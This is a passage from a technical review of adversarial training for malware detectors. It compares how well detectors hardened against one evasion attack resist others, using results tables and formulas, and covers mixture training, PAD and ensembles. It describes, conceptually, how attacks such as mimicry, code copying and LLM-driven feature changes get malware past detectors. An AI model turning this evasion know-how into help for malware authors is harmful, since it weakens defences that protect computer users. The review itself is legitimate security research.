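Detectors varied widely around these averages. A random forest trained against APG let through 7.8% of APG's samples but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. After the same training, a neural network called DeepDrebin let through similar shares of both attackers' samples (13.6% and 12.1%), while a linear detector was no better protected against either attacker. After training against REPLICANT, a network called HCC let through 18.2% of REPLICANT's samples but 51.2% of APG's.

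McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. APG always makes the choice that looks best at the moment, so it keeps returning to a small set of code pieces. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the defender trains on the successful ones from throughout that process. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the 2018 experiment in which randomised rounding produced both the most varied examples and the most robust model. However, REPLICANT is also the stronger attack, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

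### New pieces of code

The protection depended heavily on which pieces of code the defender had trained against. McFadden and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the collection withheld from training. Attackers restricted to the other half had little success against the detectors trained on REPLICANT (8.7% for REPLICANT and 14.6% for APG). The researchers then let the attackers use the withheld pieces as well, adding 10% of the full collection at a time. Once REPLICANT could use the full collection, it succeeded 91.3% of the time against these detectors and 96.1% against those trained on APG. The advantage of training on REPLICANT rather than APG had shrunk from about 41 percentage points to 5.

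The attack still copied benign code into malware, but a Drebin detector receives individual features, and different pieces of code add different ones. If the training attacks mostly add calls that display adverts, the detector may learn that these calls are weak evidence that an app is benign, while still treating calls that play music as a sign that it is. An attacker who obtains a piece of code with music calls can then evade the detector.

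This result limits what the REPLICANT table can show about unseen attackers. Robustness transferred well to APG, but APG is another way of choosing among known changes. A monotone detector such as MalSets does not have this weakness, since its guarantee also covers added features that never appeared in training.

### Different attacks on the same bytes

IPR, Disp and Kreuk each change the bytes that MalConv reads in a different way. In 2024, Lucas and colleagues reported how well the most robust model trained on each attack in 2023 withstood all three. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% for attacks that have a budget.

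| Model trained with | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 26 | 78 / 94 / 99 | 65 / 90 / 95 | 96 |
| IPR | 7 | 57 / 77 / 88 | 70 / 93 / 94 | 96 |
| Disp | 13 | 5 / 8 / 11 | 36 / 55 / 71 | 93 |
| Kreuk | 19 | 50 / 66 / 80 | 19 / 37 / 50 | 87 |

Each model does best against the attack it was trained on. IPR training gives the narrowest protection. It lowers the average success rate of Disp from 90% to 74% and does not protect against Kreuk, which still succeeds up to 94% of the time.

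Disp training carries over much better. It cuts IPR success from 26% to 13%, matching the model trained on IPR, Disp and Kreuk together. It also cuts Kreuk success at the 1% budget from 65% to 36%. Kreuk training helps somewhat against Disp, whose average success falls from 90% to 65%. Disp training is more useful against IPR than IPR training is against Disp.

The models in the table were selected for their robustness, so typical models do worse. After a full epoch of Disp training, Kreuk success averaged 65% over the four iteration caps, compared with 54% for the selected model. After IPR training, the corresponding averages were 81% for Disp and 83% for Kreuk, nearly the same as for the original model. Each rate is also based on only 100 malicious programs, so the fall in IPR success from 26% to 19% after Kreuk training is a difference of about seven programs.

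Lucas and colleagues repeated the IPR and Disp training on AvastNet in 2023. All the attacks were more successful against this model, perhaps because it reads only the first 512 kilobytes of a file, so the altered bytes make up more of its input. Training again protected most against the attack used in training and somewhat against the others. They did not train an AvastNet model on Kreuk examples.

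### Changes to other parts of the file

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues also tested an attack they had not used in any of their training. It combines several changes to the structure of a Windows program, such as renaming sections, adding new ones, appending data to existing ones and invalidating the checksum. When they applied it to the same 100 malicious programs, the original model detected 23% of the altered programs and the model trained on IPR, Disp and Kreuk together detected 49%.

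Robustness did transfer, but about half of the altered malware still evaded detection. The attack also partly resembled the training data, which included Kreuk examples with bytes added in a new section at the end of the file. Lucas and colleagues give only an overall result, so it is unclear whether the model also resisted renamed sections and broken checksums. Five of the attack's seven kinds of change sometimes produced invalid files, so some successful evasions may have involved programs that no longer worked.

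The most favourable evidence for raw-byte detectors comes from training on GreedyBlock. The best model trained this way resisted IPR, Disp and Kreuk without having trained on any of them. However, Lucas and colleagues had designed GreedyBlock to imitate Disp and Kreuk, and they had used the test attacks to choose the model.

### Between feature space and file space

Robustness carries over least between attacks that change a detector's input directly and attacks that change a program. Two studies from 2022 found that training on the first kind gives little protection against the second. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw no useful gain against AIMED, whose changes pointed in different directions from those of the training attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) compared Android detectors retrained on different attacks. Retraining on altered feature vectors did not make them very robust to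 altered apps, and retraining on altered apps only sometimes helped against other ways of altering apps.

In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on a detector designed for concept drift, the gradual change in software that makes old models less accurate. Their detector, AdvDA, learns from a large set of older labelled files and a small set of new ones. One part of it converts an image of a program into 512 numbers, and a classifier uses these numbers to give a verdict. A third part, the discriminator, tries to tell from the same numbers whether the file is old or new. Training makes this as hard as possible, so that what the classifier learns from old malware also applies to new malware. The training objective is

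$$\min_{g,f}\ L_{\text{old}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{new}} + 0.02\,\Omega,$$

where $g$ is the part that produces the numbers and $f$ is the classifier. $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the classification losses on old and new files, and $\Omega$ measures how well the discriminator can separate them. To harden the detector, Li and colleagues kept this objective but replaced some of the files with adversarial versions.

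The older malware dated from March to May 2024. For each of the five monthly updates, the detector also received 500 labelled files from one month between July and November, and the researchers tested it on malware from the following month. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before, so the tests included a lot of new malware even without an attack.

Li and colleagues compared nine configurations, one of which had no defence. In six others, they used PGD to alter the new files, and either left the old files clean, altered them to raise the classification loss, or altered them to shift the model's output as far as possible from its output on the clean file. They tried each of these three options with the small and the large pixel budget described above. In the last two, they used programs altered by MalGuise, either for the new files only or for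 both old and new files.

They then attacked every model with PGD and MalGuise. PGD took 20 steps in these tests, compared with 5 in training. The results are averages over the five months and three false positive rates, and the PGD column is for attacks with the large budget.

| Training examples | PGD success (%) | MalGuise success (%) | Unmodified malware caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
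| PGD, small budget, new files only | 99.9 | 15.0 | 68.4 |
| PGD, small budget, old files altered to raise loss | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD, small budget, old files altered to shift output | 86.7 | 11.6 | 69.0 |
| PGD, large budget, new files only | 79.5 | 14.1 | 58.8 |
| PGD, large budget, old files altered to raise loss | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| PGD, large budget, old files altered to shift output | 15.6 | 14.8 | 60.1 |
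| MalGuise, new files only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training on PGD did not protect models against MalGuise, nor did training on MalGuise protect them against PGD. PGD evaded both models trained on MalGuise every time, even with the small budget. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the models trained on PGD, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. Its success varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little.

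Training on MalGuise clearly failed to stop PGD, which succeeded 100% of the time both before and after training. The evidence on whether PGD training protects against MalGuise is weaker. MalGuise rarely succeeded even against the undefended detector, and the test files, which all nine models had caught, were easier to detect than typical malware. A modest benefit from PGD training could therefore have gone unnoticed.

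The lack of protection against MalGuise matters more to a developer. MalGuise produces programs that can run, whereas changing every pixel of a program's image would mean changing bytes throughout the file, which would almost certainly break it. PGD training reduced detection of ordinary malware somewhat and gave no dependable protection against the only attack in the study that a criminal could use.

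The same experiment tested whether robustness learned on old malware carries over to new malware. It did with PGD, where altering the old files as well as the new ones reduced the success rate of small-budget attacks from 28.6% to 3.2%. With MalGuise, altering the old files added little protection despite the 76.8-fold slowdown. The detection rate for unmodified malware was also 32 to 44 percentage points lower than with no defence, depending on the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that PGD makes similar changes to any image, whereas the changes MalGuise makes depend on the particular program.

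### Why protection carries over or fails to

Training on one attack can help against another if it teaches the model to give less weight to the features or bytes that the other attack changes. The 2023 Disp experiments are relevant because Disp both moves code and inserts misleading instructions. Training on Disp examples made in a single iteration lowered IPR success from 26% to 19% but Kreuk success only from 84% to 79%. With ten iterations, IPR success fell to 13% and Kreuk success to 55%.

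Lucas and colleagues infer that moving code around already prepares the model for IPR, which changes code in similar ways. Protection against Kreuk appears only once Disp has tuned its inserted bytes to mislead the model. In support of this, training on random Disp changes gave almost no added protection against either attack, leaving success rates of 80% for Kreuk and 28% for IPR. The model trained on tuned Disp changes seems to have learned to give less weight to runs of bytes that have an unusually large effect on the score. It cannot simply have learned to ignore one location, because Disp and Kreuk put their bytes in different parts of the file. IPR inserts no such runs, which would explain why training on it does not help against Kreuk.

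PGD's small changes to every pixel and MalGuise's local changes have much less in common. Learning to tolerate one is little evidence that a model will tolerate the other, and Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the attack as well as the model.

A detector can also resist an attack for reasons unrelated to its adversarial training. Some of the changes made by DroidChameleon, a tool for disguising Android apps, don't alter the feature vector, so they can't change the detector's verdict. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* gives this as the reason all its retrained classifiers were highly robust to the tool. The low success of MalGuise against image detectors may also have a cause other than training. To find out whether adversarial training helped, researchers have to compare the model with one that didn't receive it, under the same attack.

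Training on one attack can make a model easier to evade with another. Training on the Kreuk attack with all three budgets cut the model's TPR to 17% and raised the success rate of IPR from 26% to 94%. Small changes were then enough to push the malware it still detected below the threshold.

More training examples do not necessarily give broader protection. *Phantomware* fine-tuned MalConv on adversarial variants of one malware family, Vflooder, and tested it on ten real samples that the malware's developers released later. The original model detected one of the ten. Fine-tuning on five variants made by extending the file header raised this to all ten, while fine-tuning on 49 variants made by inserting content between sections raised it only to four. The 49 variants lay close together in the model's internal representation, and the five lay further from the original malware. The test used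 very few files, and they were new malware rather than new attacks, but the result fits McFadden and colleagues' explanation for REPLICANT.

There is good evidence that robustness partly transfers to unseen attacks. In the clearest cases, the unseen attack made some of the same changes as the training attack or otherwise resembled it. No study has shown that adversarial training protects against arbitrary attacks, and experiments of this kind could not show it, because researchers can test only a limited set of attacks. REPLICANT recovered once it could use the withheld code, which shows how quickly protection can disappear when an attacker gains new options.

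### Testing a defence only against its own attack

Some studies still report only how well a hardened detector resists the attack it was trained on. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) used large language models to disguise Android malware. Their system, LAMLAD, adds features to the malware's list of Drebin features and keeps all the original ones. One language model proposes the additions, and another judges whether the resulting list looks malicious and explains why. The researchers then give the final list to a conventional detector and count how often it classifies the malware as benign.

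The LAMLAD attack evaded three detectors (a linear model, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network) up to 97.5% of the time, with about three attempts per sample on average. Against the same detectors, two existing attacks succeeded less often, EvadeDroid about 80% to 85% of the time and HIV about 91% to 93%.

As a defence, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam added 200 of LAMLAD's examples to the training data and retrained the detectors once, which is adversarial retraining, though they call it adversarial training. Attack success fell by an average of 31% for the linear model, 33% for the neural network and between 40% and 48% for the decision trees. LAMLAD still succeeded more than 60% of the time against the linear model and the neural network, and about half the time against the trees. They call the defence effective, which seems generous, although 200 examples is very few to add to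 a training set of about 32,000 apps.

The test also does not measure robustness to other attacks, because the researchers did not run EvadeDroid or HIV against the retrained detectors. Even for LAMLAD, the test is undemanding. The language models finish altering the features before the detector sees them, so the attack does not search for weaknesses in the retrained detector, which only has to recognise more examples of the kind it has just trained on. By contrast, the new REPLICANT attackers that McFadden and colleagues trained against each hardened detector could search for its remaining errors.

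In the other experiments, testing only against the training attack would have missed most of the remaining risk. IPR evades the IPR-trained model 7% of the time, while Kreuk evades it up to 94% of the time, and PGD always evades the MalGuise-trained model, which MalGuise itself evades 5.1% of the time. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam had already run EvadeDroid and HIV on the undefended detectors, so with little extra work they could have run both again after retraining to see whether the 200 examples made the detectors more robust to attacks other than LAMLAD.

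## Training one model on several attacks at once

A detector trained on one attack often remains easy to evade with another, so developers have tried training a single model on several. The simplest method divides the training examples among the attacks. A more demanding method runs every attack on every malware sample and trains only on the most damaging result.

### Keeping the most damaging result

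Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied this "max" strategy for image classifiers in 2019. Researchers usually limit changes to an image by a norm, a measure of the total size of the change, and a classifier that resists changes limited by one norm may fail under another. An attacker can therefore run one attack per norm and keep the result with the highest loss. Li and Li adapted the idea to malware in 2020 under the name "mixture of attacks". For a single network, their training objective is

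$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\max_{h\in H,\ M\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(h(M;x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is an attack method from the collection $H$, $M$ is a set of changes it may make, and $h(M;x)$ is the variant it finds. $\Delta$ contains all the sets of changes considered. The first loss keeps the network accurate on the unaltered file. The second is the largest loss that any combination of method and permitted changes produces.

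Suppose four attacks on one sample produce losses of 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The network trains on the variant with the highest loss, 1.6. If that loss then falls to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the next pass trains on the variant with a loss of 0.9.

Li and Li used four versions of PGD, which follow the same gradient but convert it into steps differently. The one-norm version changes a single feature per step, the two-norm version changes all features in proportion to their gradients, and the infinity-norm version changes them all by the same small amount. The fourth uses Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature. As a result, some versions search for variants close to the original and others for very distant ones. Against an undefended network, the infinity-norm attack changed an average of 2,773 features.

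### The argument for allowing more changes

The defender also has to decide which changes the training attacks may make. Li and Li argue for allowing as many as possible, and support this with a short theorem. If every change in the set $M_1$ is also in $M_2$, then

$$L\big(f(h(M_1;x)),y\big)\ \le\ L\big(f(h(M_2;x)),y\big).$$

For example, $M_1$ might let the attacker add permissions, while $M_2$ also lets the attacker hide API calls. The worst variant that $M_1$ allows is also available under $M_2$, so the worst variant under $M_2$ is at least as damaging. The defender can therefore merge all the sets and search only the merged one. With four methods and three sets of changes, this reduces the number of searches per sample from the twelve that the "max" strategy would need to four.

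The proof requires $h$ to find the exact worst variant, and no practical method can do this for an ordinary neural network. A real search may do worse when it has more options. Suppose adding feature A raises a sample's loss from 0.1 to 1.2, adding B raises it to 0.3, and adding both raises it to 0.2. A search that may only add A finds the loss of 1.2. If the search may add either feature and the gradient at the start is steeper for B, it adds B and stops at a loss of 0.3, because adding A as well would lower the loss.

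Li and Li acknowledge this condition and report that their PGD attacks agreed well with the theorem in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. The mixture addresses the same problem, since a defender with an exact maximiser would need only one attack. The theorem also compares losses for a fixed model, so it does not show that a network can learn to resist everything in the larger set, or how much accuracy it would lose in the process.

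Their experiments let the training attacks turn some features off as well as on, whereas the 2018 Windows study only allowed adding features. The detector received 10,000 Drebin features, of which 8,619 were names of app components, such as screens and background services. An attacker can rename many of these components and hide some API calls, which is why the experiments allowed some features to be turned off. The attacks could add permissions but not remove them.

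### Results on two Android datasets

Li and Li trained networks on two collections of Android apps. The first, Drebin, contained 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. The second, newer collection, from the Androzoo repository, contained 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from the second half of 2017. They attacked 800 malware samples from each test set.

The table gives the percentage of these samples that each model still detected. "One attack" means the network trained with randomised rounding, the best method from the 2018 study.

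| Attack used in the test | Drebin: no defence | Drebin: one attack | Drebin: mixture | Androzoo: no defence | Androzoo: one attack | Androzoo: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.6 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| One-norm PGD | 0.0 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 22.6 | 37.9 | 89.9 |
| Two-norm PGD | 0.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| Infinity-norm PGD | 0.0 | 48.8 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 97.8 | 52.4 |
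| Adam PGD | 0.4 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 50.3 | 85.1 | 93.5 |
| Mixture of all four | 0.0 | 30.1 | 71.1 | 22.6 | 37.3 | 42.3 |
| Repeated mixture | 0.0 | 22.8 | 65.1 | 22.6 | 36.0 | 29.8 |
| Mimicry with 30 benign apps | 10.6 | 62.1 | 80.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 22.9 |

The largest gain was against one-norm PGD, where detection on Drebin rose from 41.5% to 90.1%. The mixture model also resisted other attacks that change one feature at a time much better, although it had not trained on them. Under the one-bit attack from the 2018 study, it detected 92.0% on Drebin, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on one attack. On Androzoo, the figures were 92.1% and 39.0%.

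This improvement may come from one attack in the mixture rather than from mixing attacks. Training with randomised rounding can leave a model vulnerable to variants with only a few changes, and the mixture includes one-norm PGD, which searches for such variants. Li and Li did not train a model on one-norm PGD alone, so their results don't show how much the other three attacks contributed.

The repeated mixture was much harder to resist. It runs all four attacks, keeps the most damaging result and starts again from that result, for up to five rounds. On Drebin, the mixture model still detected 65.1% of the malware. On Androzoo it detected only 29.8%, about 7 percentage points more than the undefended network and 6 points fewer than the model trained on one attack.

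The test attacks also had far more steps than the training attacks. In training, the four attacks together took up to 350 steps per sample. In the tests, three of them could take 1,000 steps each and the one-norm attack could take 100. If the same limits applied within the repeated mixture, that attack could take up to 15,500 steps. The model had thus learned to resist short searches, but longer searches found variants that training had missed.

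Training on several attacks can also weaken protection against one of them. Under infinity-norm PGD on Androzoo, the model trained on one attack detected 97.8% of the malware, while the mixture model detected 52.4%. Li and Li suggest that a model trained to reduce its loss over four attacks resists each of them less well than a specialised model would. The "max" rule may add to this, because an attack that rarely produces the highest loss rarely supplies a training example.

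Some evidence suggests that the protection extends to altered apps, not just altered vectors. Li and Li disguised Android malware with an existing tool that renames variables, encrypts strings, hides calls and inserts junk code. When all four techniques were combined, the undefended Androzoo network detected 13.8% of the apps, the network trained on one attack detected 34.5%, and the mixture model detected 48.3%. But these percentages are all multiples of 1/29, so the sample may have contained as few as 29 apps.

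### Why mimicry remains effective

For each malware sample, Li and Li's mimicry attack tried 30 benign apps as guides and kept the successful variant with the fewest changes. On Androzoo, the mixture model detected 22.9% of the malware under this attack, compared with 58.1% when the attacker had only one guide.

Adversarial training makes the network classify a larger region of the feature space as malicious. Mimicry moves malware into regions that benign apps already occupy, so the network cannot learn to flag it there without also flagging some of those apps. If the altered malware and a benign app have identical vectors, the detector must classify them the same way. Li and Li suggest that malware in the Androzoo collection was already closer to benign apps, which would explain the lower detection rates there.

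Li and Li also write that no learned classifier can detect such attacks effectively, but their experiment does not establish this. Malware often cannot match a benign app completely, because it has to keep some of the permissions and calls it uses. The mixture model had also never trained on mimicry, because Li and Li limited its training to gradient-based attacks to save time.

In 2023, Li, Cui and colleagues tried training on mimicry, using a detector they had already hardened with other attacks. Ten additional epochs on mimicry examples raised detection of Drebin malware disguised with 30 guides from 74.3% to 83.6%. Giving adversarial examples ten times as much weight in training instead raised it to 85.3%. Both changes made the model less accurate on unmodified apps. The overlap between malware and benign apps limits how much such training can improve detection of mimicry.

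### Training on IPR, Disp and Kreuk together

Lucas and colleagues tested the simpler method on raw-byte detectors in 2023. They divided MalConv's adversarial examples evenly among the IPR, Disp and Kreuk attacks without comparing the losses. IPR and Disp ran for up to five iterations, and Kreuk could increase a file's size by up to 1%. The table compares this model with models trained on only one of these attacks. Rates for Disp and Kreuk are averages over budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%.

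| Test attack | Success before adversarial training (%) | After training on that attack alone (%) | After training on all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| Disp | 90 | 9 | 14 |
| Kreuk | 84 | 30 | 21 |

The comparison favours specialised training against IPR and Disp, where it appears better, because the specialised models trained on attacks with up to ten iterations and the three-attack model trained on attacks with up to five. When specialised Disp training also stopped at five iterations, Disp succeeded 13% of the time. It succeeded 14% of the time against the three-attack model, even though only a third of that model's training examples came from Disp.

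The three-attack model resisted Kreuk attacks better than the model trained on Kreuk alone, probably because Disp training also helps against them. The gap of nine percentage points is uncertain because both rates come from 100 malicious programs, but there is no sign that splitting the training time among attacks made Kreuk training less effective.

Lucas and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an ensemble of specialised models might do better than one model trained on all the attacks. Their three-attack model also missed more ordinary malware than the IPR and Disp models did.

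### What each added attack costs

The "max" strategy runs every attack on every sample, so the computation adds up even though training uses only one result per sample. Li and Li's mixture took up to 350 gradient steps per sample, compared with 100 for either of their single-attack methods. Training on the repeated mixture could take five times as many steps as the mixture alone.

Dividing the examples among the attacks takes much less processor time, because the total depends on the average time per attack. The table shows the processor time for the 220,000 examples in one epoch, based on the times that Lucas and colleagues measured for working programs. They did not try the "max" strategy, so the last row is an estimate based on about 3 seconds for each Kreuk attack.

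| Training examples | Seconds per example | Processor time for one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Disp | 63 | 160 days |
| IPR | 132 | 336 days |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk, divided evenly | 66 | 168 days |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk, keeping the worst | about 198 | about 504 days |

Adding Kreuk to an even split of IPR and Disp would reduce the average time from about 98 seconds to 66, because Kreuk attacks are so quick. The disadvantage is that each attack then supplies fewer examples, about 73,000 in the three-attack run.

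Running all three attacks and training only on the example with the highest loss would triple the computation, and it might not improve protection against all three. IPR evaded the original model much less often than Disp or Kreuk did, so its examples might rarely have the highest loss. The network could then train almost entirely on the other two attacks. Dividing the training examples evenly among the attacks guarantees that the network trains on all three.

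### PAD and its second detector

Even when training combines several attacks, the search can still miss the worst variant. PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) is meant to make the search more reliable. Its second model, a neural network called the adversary detector, scores how unusual a vector is. Li, Cui and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that 5% of the validation files score above it.

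PAD uses the malware detector's verdict unless the detector labels a file benign and the file's score is above the threshold. In that case, PAD returns "not sure", and the user can either examine the file further or treat it as malicious. An attacker therefore has to make the malware look both benign and ordinary.

During training, the attack searches for a vector $x'$ that maximises

$$J(x') = L\big(f_\theta(x'),1\big)-\lambda\,\psi(x'),$$

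where 1 is the label for malware, $\psi$ is the adversary detector's score and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack is penalised for looking unusual. The second model can remove the extra peaks in the loss because the graph of $\psi$ is convex, like a bowl. Subtracting enough of a bowl from a bumpy surface leaves a dome with a single peak.

With one feature, the condition is easy to calculate. If the loss has a curvature of at most 3 everywhere and $\psi$ has a curvature of at least 1.5, then $J$ has a curvature of at most 3 − 1.5λ. With λ = 3, this limit is −1.5, so the graph of $J$ bends downwards everywhere and can have only one peak. With λ = 1, the limit is 1.5, so $J$ may have several peaks.

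PAD mixes attacks by comparing one-norm, two-norm and infinity-norm moves at every step and taking the best one, instead of running each attack to the end and comparing the results. It can therefore change a few features at one step and many at the next. PAD still took longer to train than any of the seven other models in the study.

In the 2023 tests, PAD resisted the repeated mixture much better than a network trained on an ordinary mixture of three PGD attacks. It detected 88.7% of the attacked malware on Drebin, compared with 69.6% for the other network, and 83.5% on Malscan, compared with 47.1%. PAD was only slightly better against mimicry. When the attack used 30 benign apps as guides, PAD detected 53.7% of the Malscan malware and the other network detected 52.5%.

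### What PAD guarantees

Li, Cui and colleagues describe PAD as a provable defence, but their theorems are about the training process. Besides the weak bound on the inner search, they prove a theorem about the outer minimisation. It says that over $N$ updates, the average size of the gradient of the worst-case loss is at most

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N}}+B.$$

$A$ depends on the starting loss, the smoothness of the model and the randomness of the updates. Four times as many updates halve the first term. $B$ depends on how far the inner search falls short of the worst variant, and more training does not reduce it. With 10,000 features and a few dozen steps, the theoretical value of $B$ is almost as large as it would be without any search.

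Even a gradient of zero would mean only that small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss, which could still be high. PAD therefore does not guarantee that it will detect any particular altered file. If the monotone detector MalSets detects a file, however, it is guaranteed to still detect that file after any features are added.

The theorems also require $J$ to have a single peak. The researchers checked this by measuring the curvature of $J$ for 100 files from each collection. $J$ curved strongly downwards in some directions, as intended, but on Malscan it still curved upwards in others, so the condition for the guarantee was not fully met there. An attacker can also choose a smaller λ than the defender used, since the adversary detector's score only has to stay below the threshold.

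### The 2025 re-evaluation

In their 2025 experiments on Malscan, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tested mixture training and PAD, using the same attack as against randomised rounding. The attack, called σ-binary, has to keep the number of changed features small, but a count of changed features has no useful gradient. It therefore uses a smooth approximation,

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

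where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and σ is a small positive number. If σ is 0.01, a full change of 1 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 counts as only about 0.01. The sum is therefore close to the number of features that have really changed. When a model has an adversary detector, the attack also searches for the best balance between evading that detector and evading the malware detector.

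The table gives the attack's success rate when it could change at most 10 features, at most 50, or any number. The last column is the median number of changes among successful variants. For the models with an adversary detector, files marked "not sure" count as detected.

| Defence | At most 10 changes (%) | At most 50 changes (%) | No limit (%) | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
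| PAD's type of adversary detector, without adversarial training | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Training with randomised rounding | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

Training on the mixture gave the best protection against small changes. Successful variants typically needed 30 changes, three times as many as against the model trained with randomised rounding. But with no limit on the number of changes, the attack succeeded on almost every app. PAD did slightly better in that case, by about 64 of the 3,104 apps tested, but clearly worse when the attacker could change up to 10 or 50 features.

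The adversary detector gave no measurable protection without adversarial training. Three other kinds of added detector in the study also failed on more than 90% of apps within 10 changes. Most of PAD's benefit against an informed attacker therefore seems to come from adversarial training rather than from the adversary detector alone.

PAD's second model, the adversary detector, gave substantial protection only when the attacker did not know about it. In that test, σ-binary got every sample past the malware detector, but the adversary detector flagged 96.68% of them, so only 3.32% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker took both models into account, 94.56% succeeded.

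These results are far worse than those from 2023, only partly because of the new attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran the three familiar kinds of PGD with longer searches, better tuning and more careful rounding. The table shows the percentage of attacked Malscan malware that each study's models failed to detect.

| Attack | Mixture model, 2023 | Mixture model, 2025 | PAD, 2023 | PAD, 2025 |
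|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-norm PGD | 28.3 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 69.1 |
| Two-norm PGD | 18.5 | 91.8 | 4.1 | 79.9 |
| Infinity-norm PGD | 0.5 | 84.1 | 0.6 | 75.5 |

Li, Cui and colleagues had said that PAD resisted repeated attacks because its convergence guarantee made further iterations unhelpful. The 2025 results are evidence against that explanation, although the attacks differed in more than the number of steps and the two studies may have trained their models differently. The simplest interpretation is that the 2023 attacks stopped too early or lost their effect when rounded.

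The success rates with no limit on changes may exaggerate the danger from real malware, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered feature vectors without building the corresponding apps. But 30 changes may not be hard for an attacker to make, since copying pieces of benign apps into malware changed more than 20 features on average in Scano and colleagues' tests. A defender who relies on mixture training needs to know how many features an attacker can change in a working app, because attacks with 50 changes evaded the best of these models about two times in three.

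## Adversarial training combined with ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one verdict. If the models make different mistakes, the others may still detect an altered program that evades one of them. Developers can add adversarial training to an ensemble in several ways, and published results range from large gains to clear losses.

### Four designs with similar names

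A plain ensemble contains models that have never trained on adversarial examples.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and others introduced for image classifiers in 2017, produces a single model despite its name. The developer makes adversarial examples against several trained models and adds these examples to the new model's training data. In ordinary adversarial training, a network can lower its loss by distorting its own gradients, so that the search for adversarial examples finds only weak ones. Examples made against other models do not depend on those gradients. According to *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, the method improves protection against black-box attacks, but Tramèr and his co-authors did not consider attackers who adapt to the target model's outputs.

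In an ensemble of separately hardened models, the developer adversarially trains each model on its own and then combines them. No attack during training targets their combined verdict.

In joint adversarial training of an ensemble, each attack targets the models' combined prediction, and the resulting examples update all the models. Li and Li adopted this design in 2020, citing 2018 experiments by Grefenstette and others in which joint training produced more robust ensembles than combining models that had been adversarially trained separately.

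### Ensembles without adversarial training

The 2019 study tested a plain ensemble of three different networks: a wide one with two layers of 1,000 neurons, a deep one with eight layers of 64, and a small one. The data were 398 Android apps described by the permissions they request. The ensemble missed 8.7% of unaltered malware, compared with 11.7% for a single network. Of the twelve attacks, the seven that always evaded the single network also always evaded the ensemble. Another attack, which adds several features per step, did not increase the share of malware that the single network missed, but it always evaded the ensemble.

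The only clear benefit was against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to generate variants; its evasion rate fell from 77.1% to 12.5%. The test set had only about 50 malicious apps, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign of general protection. Adversarial training of a single network reduced the evasion rate of the rounding attacks from 100% to 7.8%.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested plain ensembles on several kinds of security data. On network traffic, an attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's answers, evaded a single decision tree 99.7% of the time, a random forest 13.7% and boosted trees 22.0%. It evaded an ensemble of tree models 50.9% of the time, more often than it evaded the random forest or the boosted trees alone. An attack that needs only the model's verdicts evaded the tree ensemble 99.7% of the time and an ensemble of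 trees and networks 96.6%. An ensemble of networks, evaded 65.6% of the time, did somewhat better than any of the four individual networks tested (68.4% to 78.5%).

Random forests and boosted trees are themselves ensembles, often of hundreds of trees. In the Android tests reported in *DeepTrust* in 2025, boosted trees caught 73.4% of unaltered malware but only 0.2% after an attacker changed up to 25 features. A random forest's detection rate fell from 54.4% to 5.3%.

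### How Li and Li harden an ensemble as a whole

Li and Li's ensemble consists of five small networks. Each network computes two raw numbers, called logits, one for "benign" and one for "malicious". The softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. The ensemble takes a weighted average of the logits before this conversion:

$$\bar F(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{l} w_i Z_i(x)\Big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{l} w_i=1$$

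Here $Z_i(x)$ contains the logits of network $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $l$ is the number of networks.

Suppose the difference between the malicious and benign logits is 2, 1 and −4 in three networks. With equal weights, the average difference is about −0.33, which corresponds to a malware probability of 42%. The ensemble therefore classifies the file as benign, although two of its three members classify it as malicious. An attacker can thus evade the ensemble by fooling one network by a large enough margin. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average difference is 0.4 and the probability rises to 60%, so the choice of weights can change the classification.

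Training uses the mixture-of-attacks objective with the ensemble in place of the single network, so the four versions of PGD attack the ensemble's combined output. Li and Li call this loss $J$.

In a second version, they try to make the networks differ from one another by adding a separate loss for each:

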